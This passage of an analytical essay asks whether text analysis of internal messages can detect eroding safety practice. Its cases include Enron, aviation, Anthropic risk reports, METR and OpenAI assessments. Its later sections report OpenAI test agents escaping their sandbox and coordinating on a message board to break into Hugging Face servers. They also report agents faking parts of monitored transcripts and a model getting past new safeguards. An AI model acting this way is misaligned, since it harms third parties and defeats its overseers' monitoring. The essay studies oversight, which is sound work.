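Somebody spoke up about a hazard in all but two of the accidents. In 33 of them, crew members repeatedly ignored or rejected concerns. Before Kalitta flight 808 stalled and crashed, for example, the flight engineer twice warned that the plane was too slow while the others were looking for a strobe light on the ground. But in 82 accidents the coders found only good listening. Some of these crews noticed the danger too late, and others had a problem they couldn't fix, such as ice in the engines. A search for unanswered concerns would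 have found Kalitta 808 but missed those 82 accidents.

Worse listening was associated with more damage to the plane, but it accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation. Noort and colleagues excluded normal flights and close calls to study behavior during accidents, so their results can't show how often a crew ignores a concern and lands safely.

Around 1981, airlines began to train crews in teamwork and speaking up. In the transcripts from after that date, Noort and colleagues found that crews responded better to concerns but raised fewer of them. Anyone using the number of concerns to measure openness would therefore have recorded a decline.

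### Enron's emails

After the energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001, US regulators released about 500,000 emails from 158 of its employees. Researchers have used them ever since because few companies' internal emails are public.

The best-known result comes from studying who emailed whom at Enron, rather than what the emails said. Ross Dawson's *Uncovering high-value applications of organizational network analysis* describes this research, by Collingsworth and Menezes at the Florida Institute of Technology. They counted cliques, groups whose members exchanged emails with each other but not with outsiders. A month before Enron collapsed, the number of active cliques rose from 100 to 800, which Dawson takes as a sign of falling trust and rising stress.

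The change came before the bankruptcy, but by November 2001 Enron had already announced a huge loss and federal regulators were investigating it, so staff may have been reacting to the news. Employees also wrote to a wider range of colleagues across formal roles during the crisis, which doesn't fit easily with the idea of people retreating into closed groups. Network results from these emails can change a great deal depending on how many messages count as a relationship. And because the researchers studied only Enron, nobody can tell from this work how often cliques multiply at a company that is merely reorganizing.

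The content of the emails has been less revealing. The mood of the messages over time gave no insight into Enron's financial health. Taylor, Leibbrandt and Powers, in *Anywhere but Here*, searched the emails for signs of stress among employees, using methods with and without labelled examples. They already knew that Enron was in crisis, so a positive result would show that stress leaves traces in email, but not that anyone could have used them as a warning.

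### Safety reports and safety talks

Most text analysis in safety has used the large collections of incident reports held by airlines, railways and hospitals. *Applications of natural language processing in aviation safety* (Nanyonga, Joiner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 studies, over half of them based on one US database of reports by pilots and other aviation staff. Most of the studies sorted reports or summarized what they were about. In one, software that had not been trained on labelled reports matched the existing categories 44 percent of the time. In another, BERT, a language model from 2018, answered about 70 percent of questions about the reports correctly. Both tools are old, and current models would probably do better.

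Nanyonga and colleagues hope that such methods will find precursors in reports of near misses, but none of the results they describe shows that a pattern in the reports preceded an accident. The railway study doesn't show this either, nor does *System-wide analysis of qualitative hospital incident data* (Engstrom, Kenny and colleagues, 2024), which analyzed 1,245 incidents at a network of Australian hospitals and concluded that such analysis was feasible. Incident reports also differ from the text that matters for safety erosion, because people file them after recognizing that an event has to do with safety. The engineer in the invented thread thought that the open files were noise, and wouldn't have filed a report.

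Construction crews hold a short meeting before work to plan the day and discuss hazards. *The Lens of Language Intelligence* (Nelson and Pettinger, 2024), a vendor-linked source, reports that Nelson and researchers in Buffalo recorded more than 5,000 of these meetings at 74 sites. Machine learning models scored each meeting on qualities such as how many people took part, how good the questions were, and how specifically the crew discussed hazards. At one company, sites with an average score below 2.5 out of 3 had nearly four times more injuries than sites above it.

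Nelson and Pettinger's article promotes an app that does this scoring, and it omits information needed to judge the result. It doesn't give the number of injuries or explain how the researchers chose the cutoff of 2.5. It also doesn't establish that the low-scoring talks came before the injuries, or that the sites were doing equally dangerous work. A crew pouring concrete 20 floors up might have both more injuries and more hurried meetings. Until someone without a stake in the app repeats the work, the figure shows only a difference between two groups of sites.

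Nelson and Pettinger found that written safety plans were often boilerplate or copied from earlier plans, and seldom matched what the crew talked about. A detector that read only the plans would often have scored reused text rather than the crew's discussion. In 40 percent of the talks, only one person spoke.

### Agreement between models and human coders

A method that can't find what trained people find in a text has little chance of finding precursors. When signs are rare, the percentage of messages on which a model and a human agree can hide the model's misses. Suppose a human coder marks a sign in 20 of 1,000 messages. A model also marks 20, but only 10 are the same messages. The two agree on 980 messages, or 98 percent, although the model missed half of what the human found.

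Researchers therefore use statistics that correct for chance agreement, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. These statistics estimate chance differently, so they can give very different results for rare signs. In this example, Krippendorff's alpha is 0.49 and Gwet's AC1 is 0.98. A detector's reported agreement of 0.98 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which statistic was used.

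Human coders don't agree perfectly either. Noort and colleagues' coders reached 0.62 on Gwet's AC1 when deciding whether a speaker had raised a hazard, and that figure comes from only two transcripts. The coders in *The Ecological Assessment of Responses to Speaking-up tool* agreed more, even though they had the harder task of choosing between several kinds of response. In each of four rounds, four people tried the scheme on ten transcripts, discussed their disagreements and revised it. Three of them then coded 110 new transcripts, and someone who had not worked on the scheme coded 50 of these. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.73 and 0.77, and Gwet's AC1 was between 0.80 and 0.87.

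These results suggest that better rules and practice would reduce the disagreements between Readers A and B, though probably not as much as for cockpit conversation. Pilots use standard phrases, everyone in the cockpit is on the same flight, and replies usually come within seconds, while in a company a reply may come three days later in a different channel.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of a language model with trained human coders at identifying ignored concerns or loosening safety practice in an organization's internal messages. The EARS transcripts would be an obvious place to start, because a model could apply the same written scheme to the same conversations as the human coders. In finance, Kai Li and colleagues used generative AI to extract statements about corporate culture from analysts' reports, earnings calls and employee reviews, and to link each type of culture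 with its perceived causes and effects. They found that investors react when an analyst's report covers culture. So a language model can extract organized claims about culture from a very large body of text, but the study measured the stock market's reaction and did not rate safety.

A model that matched human coders on unanswered concerns could still predict accidents poorly. Research on hiring shows that the gap between agreement and prediction can be large. *Psychometric properties of automated video interview competency assessments*, a study by the developers of a system that scores job applicants, reports an average correlation of 0.66 between measures of the same skill. The correlation between measures of different skills was 0.58, which suggests that the scores largely reflected a general impression of the applicant. The scores' correlation with outcomes at five organizations was only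 0.24.

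## What AI developers write down and who is allowed to read it

Text analysis can find signs of safety erosion only in documents that analysts are allowed to read. An AI developer's staff produce at least six kinds of text where these signs could appear. They ask questions and argue in chat, and they report test results in evaluation reports. Before a release, managers hold a launch review and record their decision. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use. A policy exception is permission to skip or postpone a step that the company's rules require, much like a NASA waiver. An incident write-up explains what went wrong and what the company plans to do about it.

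| Text | Fixed form? | Signs it could carry | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | No | Unanswered concern, shifted burden, schedule | The answer may be in a meeting or another channel |
| Evaluation reports | Yes, one per model | Renamed anomaly, past success, silence | Tests change as models outgrow them |
| Launch reviews | Yes, one per release | Schedule, past success, soft wording | Summaries lose detail |
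| Safety cases | Mostly | Past success, soft wording, silence | Their writers are arguing for a conclusion |
| Policy exceptions | Yes, if the company keeps a register | Renewed waiver, schedule | Informal exceptions leave no entry |
| Incident write-ups | Partly | Renamed anomaly, soft wording | People write them only once they recognize an incident |

Chat probably contains the most signs, but it is the hardest text to interpret. Recurring documents with a fixed format are a better place to start because a reader can see when an entry changes or disappears. Suppose the invented company's evaluation report has a line for files that a model opened outside the sandbox. The line lists five cases "under investigation" for one model and nine cases of "known sandbox noise" for the next, and the third report has no such line. A reader could tell from three pages that the anomaly was renamed and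 then no longer reported. The reader would still need the chat, or a conversation with the evaluation team, to find out whether anyone had investigated.

### Comparing two editions of a risk report

Anthropic publishes a system card with each model release and a risk report every three to six months, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). A system card describes a model's behavior and test results.

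Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) called its first threat model, an account of how serious harm might come about, "Sabotage". Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" first instead. The change could be a softening, since "sabotage" is the blunter term, but Anthropic may just have widened the section to include harm that a misaligned model could do without sabotaging anything.

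The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a change to one of the report's thresholds. The threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to build them, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic acknowledged in August that its models may give such people significant uplift, but judged that they did not meet the new threshold. This resembles how NASA, when reviewing the shuttle seals, kept finding reasons to accept deeper burns. However, Anthropic listed the change in the report's introduction, and the first version of the threshold may simply have been badly drafted. It would look more like normalization if staff proposed the new wording only after results showed the models close to the old threshold, but the published reports don't include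 the internal discussion that could settle this.

In another change, this one toward more alarm, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. A fair comparison has to count changes like this too, or every company will appear to be taking safety less seriously over time.

Comparing editions would also have missed the most serious lapse that The Next Web describes. For 11 months, the filters meant to stop models from helping to build biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rated and tested Anthropic's models. The contractors generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had turned off both the filters and the logging. Anthropic later wrote that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", so that edition had no wording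 about the platforms to compare. Anthropic has since corrected the report and now rates the risk its models posed then as "low" instead of "very low".

### What METR could read at Anthropic

METR's access to Anthropic grew considerably in about a year. For a 2025 pilot, METR received existing internal materials, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. METR later reviewed part of the February 2026 report and noted that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including an internal survey of how staff used models. METR had seen some of this evidence in other work with Anthropic, but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out.

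Evaluators did not all have the same access even to the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but made no redactions.

A different METR team worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team's effort at about two and a half full-time staff. The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny doesn't mention Slack, the workplace chat service, but the team may well have seen some messages during its 11 weeks there.

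On 15 October, while this work was under way, Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for six METR employees, who received company equipment and workspace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. It wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does.

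Anthropic can still redact non-public information. METR may disclose that redactions occurred and whether its findings depended significantly on what Anthropic removed. In the assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted evidence that included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes it harder for outsiders to rely on METR's reading of it.

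Bot Mutiny also reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR would have examined how the company divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety work. Such figures would help anyone studying safety erosion, because they show what a company does independently of what people write about it.

The redaction rules could hinder a study of language more than a study of capabilities. After an earlier exercise involving several companies, METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that the redactions had removed "interesting pieces of color" supporting its key claims. The public report did not always mention these removals, because METR decided case by case whether they were relevant enough to its conclusions. A finding about the speed of research can be supported without quoting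 employees, but a finding that a team had started calling a breach "noise" depends on their remarks. An evaluator would therefore need permission to publish short anonymous quotations, or at least counts of how often people used each term.

METR could still compare public and private wording because it read the private version of the August report for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while its private central estimate was just under two. Privately, Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

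The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate but left out the uncertainty. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A reader with only the public version would have had much less reason to suspect this. Comparing the two versions revealed the omission without anyone having to wait for an accident.

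Anthropic itself carried out the closest thing to a systematic reading of internal language. It gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5, one of its most capable models, access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft of the August report misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. According to The Next Web, the model finished in 24 minutes and judged the section it reviewed largely faithful. But it also wrote that one part was "more reassuring than the full record supports", and that some evaluations had leaked into training data. It also objected to Anthropic's complete redaction of an incident it considered especially informative. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but did not expand the report to address them.

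This shows that a model can compare an official document with the conversations behind it quickly enough for the results to be used before publication. It is unclear whether the model found everything, because no human team appears to have checked the same record independently. Claude was also assessing a report about Claude models, a conflict of interest noted at the start of its review. The sources it compared came from a single period, but detecting safety erosion requires comparing sources from different periods.

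### OpenAI's embedded assessments

OpenAI, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, announced on 16 November 2026 that four organizations would work with it as assessors. Their tasks mostly concern models and safeguards:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone could detect it.
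- METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and has preliminarily agreed to test the company's monitoring again.
- Transluce will spend six weeks, starting in early December, reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behavior such as deception.
- Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

Depending on the task, OpenAI will let assessors use source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documentation, and talk to the staff responsible. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives more detailed terms. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and provides them with a temporary workspace and on-site devices. Transluce can read safety case documents and selected evaluations, but calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's. It may request more access and will publish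 what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. If a future assessor found signs of safety erosion, this committee might be a better audience than the managers whose decisions were in question. At Texas City, managers had already read the warnings and settled on the wrong remedy.

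Apollo Research's agreement bars it from publishing information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions.

This rule is defensible because an employee may be mistaken, or may describe one team's problem as if it were company policy, and because formal attestation makes OpenAI responsible for the accuracy of what it confirms. But the rule suits some findings much better than others. OpenAI could easily confirm that a team had postponed a test twice, but it would have more trouble confirming that the team had stopped taking the test seriously, because safety erosion is by definition a change that the organization doesn't recognize. Managers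 might sincerely refuse to attest to it. An assessor would therefore do better to ask OpenAI to confirm dates and decisions, and draw its own conclusion from them.

The simplest way to check an unanswered concern is to ask the person who raised it, and the rule affects this too. If someone on OpenAI's pre-approved list told Apollo that nobody had replied, Apollo could look for written proof or request attestation. If an employee not on the list approached Apollo, the assessors would have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

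Critics compare these terms with the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators on 12 September, after the company's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that "Nobody has access to internal Slack." She argued that conversations with employees help evaluators find what they have missed. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and thinks the four organizations are credible, but concludes that the terms do not meet Altman's commitment.

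OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for "key, relevant and timely safety claims". Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI presents the program as fulfilling the White House Accord, an agreement in which AI companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Transluce expects broader access in a follow-up assessment in early 2027.

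In September, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) described principles in which OpenAI had also asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them. The request makes sense for security flaws, such as those that staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, found in three weeks of testing how OpenAI monitors its agents.

These reasons are fairly persuasive for the questions OpenAI has set, since an assessor doesn't need to read Slack to test whether a monitor catches a misbehaving model. The reasons are much weaker as an answer to Altman's pledge, which was about the level of access rather than particular tests. Leaving out Slack is a serious problem for a study of safety erosion, because questions and the replies that brush them off are mostly in chat, and a safety case may not include them.

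There is no public sign that Anthropic, OpenAI or the outside assessors set up any of these programs to measure safety erosion by studying internal language. METR's *Updates*, which lists its public work since 2023, includes reviews of risk reports, model evaluations and tests of monitoring systems, but no title about how a developer's staff write. A company could be running such a study privately. Otherwise, existing access would have to be extended to this new purpose, and people may object more to an evaluator reading their messages than to a review of model tests.

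### Records that come out later

Courts, legislatures and regulators can sometimes obtain documents without the company's agreement. A congressional committee got Boeing's messages this way, and regulators released Enron's emails. Employees can also leak documents. Documents obtained in these ways can include chat that no evaluator has seen, but they usually come out after something has gone wrong, and someone has often selected them to support a case. They are therefore better for testing a detector on known failures than for giving early warning.

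Legislators can also question a company directly, although it may not answer. After Anthropic's incidents in 2026, Rep. Casar's office asked in a follow-up letter whether anyone had noticed unusual activity in the test environments before 23 July, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. The letter repeated a question from 10 August that Anthropic's response had not addressed. An answer could show whether the company missed the activity or saw it and misread it, the distinction Turner cared about.

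### When models write the documents

Some of the signs depend on how people choose their words, but AI models now draft part of what a developer's staff write. Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code merged at Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware, and a typical engineer merges eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. No public figure seems to exist for how much of the company's internal prose Claude drafts. The code figure can't substitute for one, because people may let a model write a program and still write their own complaints to colleagues.

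A model could easily remove the wording that made the old memos informative. If an engineer asks it to turn angry notes about a skipped test into a professional message, the result might state the problem accurately but lose the anger. Rodney Rocha's printed draft about Columbia survived even though he never sent it. An engineer today might type the same accusation into a prompt and send only the polite version, leaving no sign in the record that the writer had been alarmed.

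Updates to the model could also produce false trends. If a company switched to a new version that tended to write "issue" instead of "failure", every team's messages might become milder in the same week, and software tracking soft wording would report a sudden change in culture. Comparing unrelated teams would be a sensible check, because a change that appears in the sales department's messages too is unlikely to be about safety. The check would be less useful if the new model softened warnings more than routine reports.

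Summaries are a more serious problem. Before both shuttle accidents, important details were lost when people prepared reports for their managers. A model might preserve such details more reliably than a busy manager would, or it might leave out the same kind of uncertainty in every summary across the company. Comparing a sample of summaries with their sources would show which it does.

The signs that depend on actions should remain more reliable. If a manager renews an exception three times without new evidence, readers can see that from the dates, whoever drafted the request. A question is also still unanswered if a model writes a polite reply that doesn't say what anyone checked. But software may find this sign harder to recognize, since a model can quickly write a paragraph that sounds like an answer.

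A developer could preserve some of the human wording by marking text that a model drafted and keeping the prompts. Prompts might be better evidence than finished memos. A request to "make this sound less alarming", followed by a milder message, would show both the soft wording and the reason for it, as the Boeing email about MCAS did. Prompts are also likely to be more private than anything staff send each other, since staff don't expect colleagues to read them.

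## Testing the idea on warnings already known from AI developers

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents in a closed environment, where each agent was supposed to work alone and without the internet. Agents got around both restrictions, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into servers of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

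OpenAI's staff wrote warnings before the attack, which makes this the best case so far for testing the signs on an AI developer. Most of the messages are still private, so outsiders can't run software on them. But a reader can consider whether software would have flagged each known record, how early, and whether executives would have learned anything new from the flag.

### The employees' emails

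Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives because they were concerned that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models well enough during tests, either to judge how advanced they were or to keep them secure. Executives answered that the tests had to be done as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. According to the employees, the company took no extra precautions. The New York Times saw the emails, and Business Standard carried its article as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

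A longer Chinese account of the same article, 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), adds that employees had for months raised concerns about testing. Staff had also asked whether the software OpenAI used for everyday security work had weaknesses. The two employees said the company either ignored such questions or acted too slowly. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, said the company took all safety concerns seriously, had internal channels for reporting them, and was improving its practices but needed to move faster.

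The exchange matches two signs on the list. The executives gave the release date as a reason to continue (schedule), and their reply didn't address the hazard (unanswered concern). Software that looked only for missing replies would have overlooked this exchange, as it would have overlooked Forkner's reply at Boeing. A language model with a rubric would probably have marked both signs if given the Times's summary of the exchange.

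That test would be too easy, though, because the reporters had already found the emails, cut the surrounding material and stated the dispute plainly. In the originals, the worry may have taken up one paragraph of a long message about something else. The executives may also have given technical reasons that the employees found unconvincing and the reporters left out.

The executives who replied would have learned very little from a flag, since they had read the warning and answered it. The leaders of the Texas City refinery were in the same position. At OpenAI, Sam Altman or the board's safety committee might have learned more. Employees told the Times that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the everyday security decisions, and that Altman was not deeply involved. The published accounts don't identify the executives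 who replied.

Counting the unresolved questions might also have helped. An executive who has answered one email about monitoring may not know that other people have been asking similar questions for months. A dated list of all the unresolved questions would be harder to attribute to a single worried employee.

### Three warnings in OpenAI's own report

On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report on the incident. It describes three occasions before the attack when staff came across the agents' behavior. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents that were using a shared software server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop.

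By the night of 4 July, the agents had overloaded the server. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The responders took the server offline, blocked the weaknesses they knew about and built a replacement. The cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again on 8 July.

| Record | Time before the break-in | Matching sign | What a flag could have added |
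| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emails about monitoring, and the reply | "Months" | Schedule, unanswered concern | Little for the executives who replied |
| A team's observation in late May | About six weeks | Unknown, because the wording is private | Early word for the security staff |
| Alert and advice to continue, 27 June | Two weeks | Possibly renamed anomaly | News for senior staff that agents were communicating |
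| Security incident, 5 July | Six days | Unknown, because the wording is private | A link to the two earlier records |

The last row is the best argument for text analysis in this case. OpenAI wrote that the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" on 5 July. But other people in the company had seen the board in May, and responders had described it eight days earlier. Software could have matched the new incident with the old alert, because both concerned agents misusing the same server. By OpenAI's account, the leaders would then have learned something they didn't know, with six days to spare.

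It would only have worked if people had written down what they saw in words that a search could connect. One team may have called it a message board while another described odd files on a server, and the team in May might have only discussed it aloud. OpenAI published no staff messages, so outsiders can't check. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticized the report for containing essentially no reasoning by OpenAI's employees. Matching incidents also doesn't require a theory of safety erosion, and an ordinary incident database with good search might have done it.

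The decision of 27 June could be a renamed anomaly if someone wrote that such activity was normal for this test. That would have been natural to write, because the test was meant to make agents hack. Some alarms that looked like hacking were bound to go off, and staff had to separate the expected ones from the rest. Without the wording, we cannot tell whether the decision renamed an anomaly or was a legitimate part of that sorting.

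On 5 July staff opened a security incident and fixed security faults. The agents had cooperated to get around their restrictions, which also raised a question for other teams about how OpenAI was training its models. OpenAI later acknowledged that agents' behavior doesn't always fit its usual incident categories. BP had a similar problem at Texas City when it filed releases from the blowdown system as environmental events. The list of signs doesn't include hazards that people report promptly but under a heading that sends the report to only some of the people who need to see it.

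Some of the evidence was public. In May, OpenAI had disclosed that a different internal model got around its sandbox to post test results on the public site GitHub, as Fortune (2026) reported in July. An executive could therefore have learned without the software that OpenAI's models sometimes left their test environments.

There may also be relevant messages that nobody outside has seen. In September Fortune (2026) described a report by the AI safety group Nightingale about OpenAI agents that had been posting on a German wiki. The posts stopped abruptly after people or systems linked to OpenAI visited the wiki. Nightingale's researchers inferred that OpenAI staff had probably noticed the agents and shut them down. If they are right, somebody at the company presumably wrote about it, and those messages could show whether staff treated the posts as a breach or a nuisance.

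### "Could have" and "should have"

OpenAI released a shorter account on the same day as its technical report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the shorter account it wrote that they "should have".

The technical report also ends with a dated table of key events. The table includes what security staff did on 5 July and 19 July but leaves out the team's observation in May and the alert of 27 June. Anyone who read only the table would conclude that staff first noticed a problem on 5 July.

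Both differences fit the definition of soft wording, and software that compared the documents could easily have found them. But neither is strong evidence that OpenAI was downplaying anything. It described the missing warnings in the body of the report, and it used the blunter verb in the account that more people were likely to read. The table lists technical events, and whoever compiled it may simply have worked from computer logs.

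### Detection or response?

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concluded that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate because the company didn't learn of the break-in until a week later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says more harshly that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". Whether OpenAI missed the signs or failed to act on them depends on the date. The employees' emails reached the right people but got a poor response. On 27 June staff detected the message board and decided to let the test run. On 5 July they responded quickly, but with an incomplete picture of the problem. Nobody at OpenAI noticed the attack while it was happening.

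OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out as it works, could have detected the problem. They covered many training runs and most of the coding that staff did with models, but OpenAI wrote that they did not run on these tests. The two employees had complained about something similar, though the published accounts don't show whether the employees meant these tests.

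OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. These monitors also analyze text, but the text is written by models instead of people. The agents' writing was much more explicit than any known staff message. One agent's reasoning included the line "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope".

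The estimate is encouraging, but OpenAI made it after the fact. While investigating, the company improved a monitor's ability to find the kinds of behavior that had occurred, so it partly tested its methods on the case that had shaped them. It gave no figure for false alarms. The text that such monitors read isn't fully reliable either. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had successfully faked small parts of about 7 percent of them. The researchers also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

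A little over a day's warning is also much less than OpenAI's staff already had. The 27 June alert came two weeks before the break-in, and they let the test continue. They might have made the same decision if a better monitor had alerted them earlier.

OpenAI now expects the staff on duty to pause an activity when a severe alert comes in, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This shifts the burden of proof from those who want to stop a test, where NASA's managers also put it during Columbia's last flight, to those who want to continue. If staff had followed this rule on 27 June, it would probably have made more difference than any analysis of their emails.

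Detection remained a problem. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI disclosed in September that its newest model had broken through the new safeguards and reached the internet. A review then found earlier unauthorized access that no one had noticed at the time.

### Two complaints from outsiders

The Times also reported two exchanges between OpenAI and outside security researchers, and the outcomes of both are known. In July, researchers at the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI they had found a way into its systems using an Anthropic model. The flaw could have let them read employees' Slack messages. OpenAI at first questioned their methods, and Stuckey wrote a scornful message in a shared Slack channel about the lengths they had gone to. He later apologized, and OpenAI paid them $6,500 for reporting the flaw.

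In September the Objective-See Foundation, a security and privacy nonprofit, reported a flaw that put users' private ChatGPT conversations at risk. The report sat in OpenAI's official program for such reports until one of the researchers, Patrick Wardle, contacted Stuckey and some friends at the company directly. They responded promptly, and OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid $500.

A program that scored hostility would have flagged Stuckey's message and ignored the executives' reply about the release date, at least if it was as businesslike as the summary suggests. But Stuckey's scornful message led to an apology and a payment, while the executives' reply led to no precautions that the employees knew of. For the Objective-See report, the dates in the reporting system alone would have shown that something was wrong. Two exchanges can't establish a pattern, and companies have routines for rewarding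 outsiders who report flaws but may have none for employees who question a test schedule. Still, these exchanges are another reason to track what people did after a complaint instead of scoring how they spoke.

### Do AI developers show normalization of deviance?

Barkett and colleagues argue that the conditions for normalization of deviance already exist at AI developers. They describe four mechanisms and support each with public evidence:

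- Production pressure comes from competition between companies and between the United States and China.
- False assurance from prior success arises when people treat good benchmark scores and uneventful releases as evidence of safety.
- Structural secrecy keeps the concerns of safety teams from reaching the people who decide on releases. The evidence includes safety researchers who resigned and said that their companies put products first.
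- Erosion of independent oversight follows from companies defining, running and enforcing their own safety evaluations.

This evidence shows the setting in which people make safety decisions, but not what a team did when it met something unexpected, which was the core of Vaughan's study of the shuttle. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that "consistency is not proof" and that the same public facts would also fit companies that are learning under difficult conditions. They also note that people in AI are far more aware of such risks than people at NASA or Boeing were, though they doubt that this awareness is enough.

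Their argument doesn't rely on the employees' emails, so the emails offer a partial check on it. Production pressure fits well, because the executives reportedly cited the release date. Structural secrecy fits the message board that staff saw in May and leaders didn't understand in July. There is no public sign that anyone at OpenAI argued that earlier tests had gone fine, so false assurance is unsupported here.

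The evidence on oversight is mixed. OpenAI brought in outside investigators about a week after it disclosed the attack and gave them more than a thousand transcripts. But the terms excluded OpenAI's own investigation and the earlier incidents in training, which would show how staff handled the warnings. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, though they acknowledge that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their judgment calls.

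Even where the mechanisms fit, the events at OpenAI don't look much like normalization of deviance. NASA's engineers all knew about the seal damage and came to accept it. At OpenAI, different groups encountered the agents' behavior over six weeks, and the leaders who handled the last occasion did not understand what the others had seen. This pattern fits better with Lemieux and Abouzeid's view of those weeks as an incubation period in Turner's sense.

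The emails raise a different difficulty. If the executives understood that monitoring was inadequate and chose the release date anyway, they made a deliberate trade-off, which Barkett and colleagues contrast with normalization. If they sincerely thought the monitoring was good enough, normalization is a better explanation. The summary isn't enough to tell which they believed, though the full thread might be.

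It is also unclear whether any safety practice at OpenAI had loosened. OpenAI wrote that its monitoring had historically focused more on staff using models for coding than on research work. So the gap may always have been there and become more dangerous as the models became more capable. A detector that looks for changes in language might miss a gap like this, because the company would not have relaxed anything.

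Barkett and colleagues propose studying public statements by former employees, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024. Such accounts are worth collecting, but people who resign in protest are not a fair sample of staff. Kokotajlo told the Times that OpenAI's safety measures seemed very poor and that other AI companies were not much better. He had left two years earlier, so he was judging recent practice from outside.

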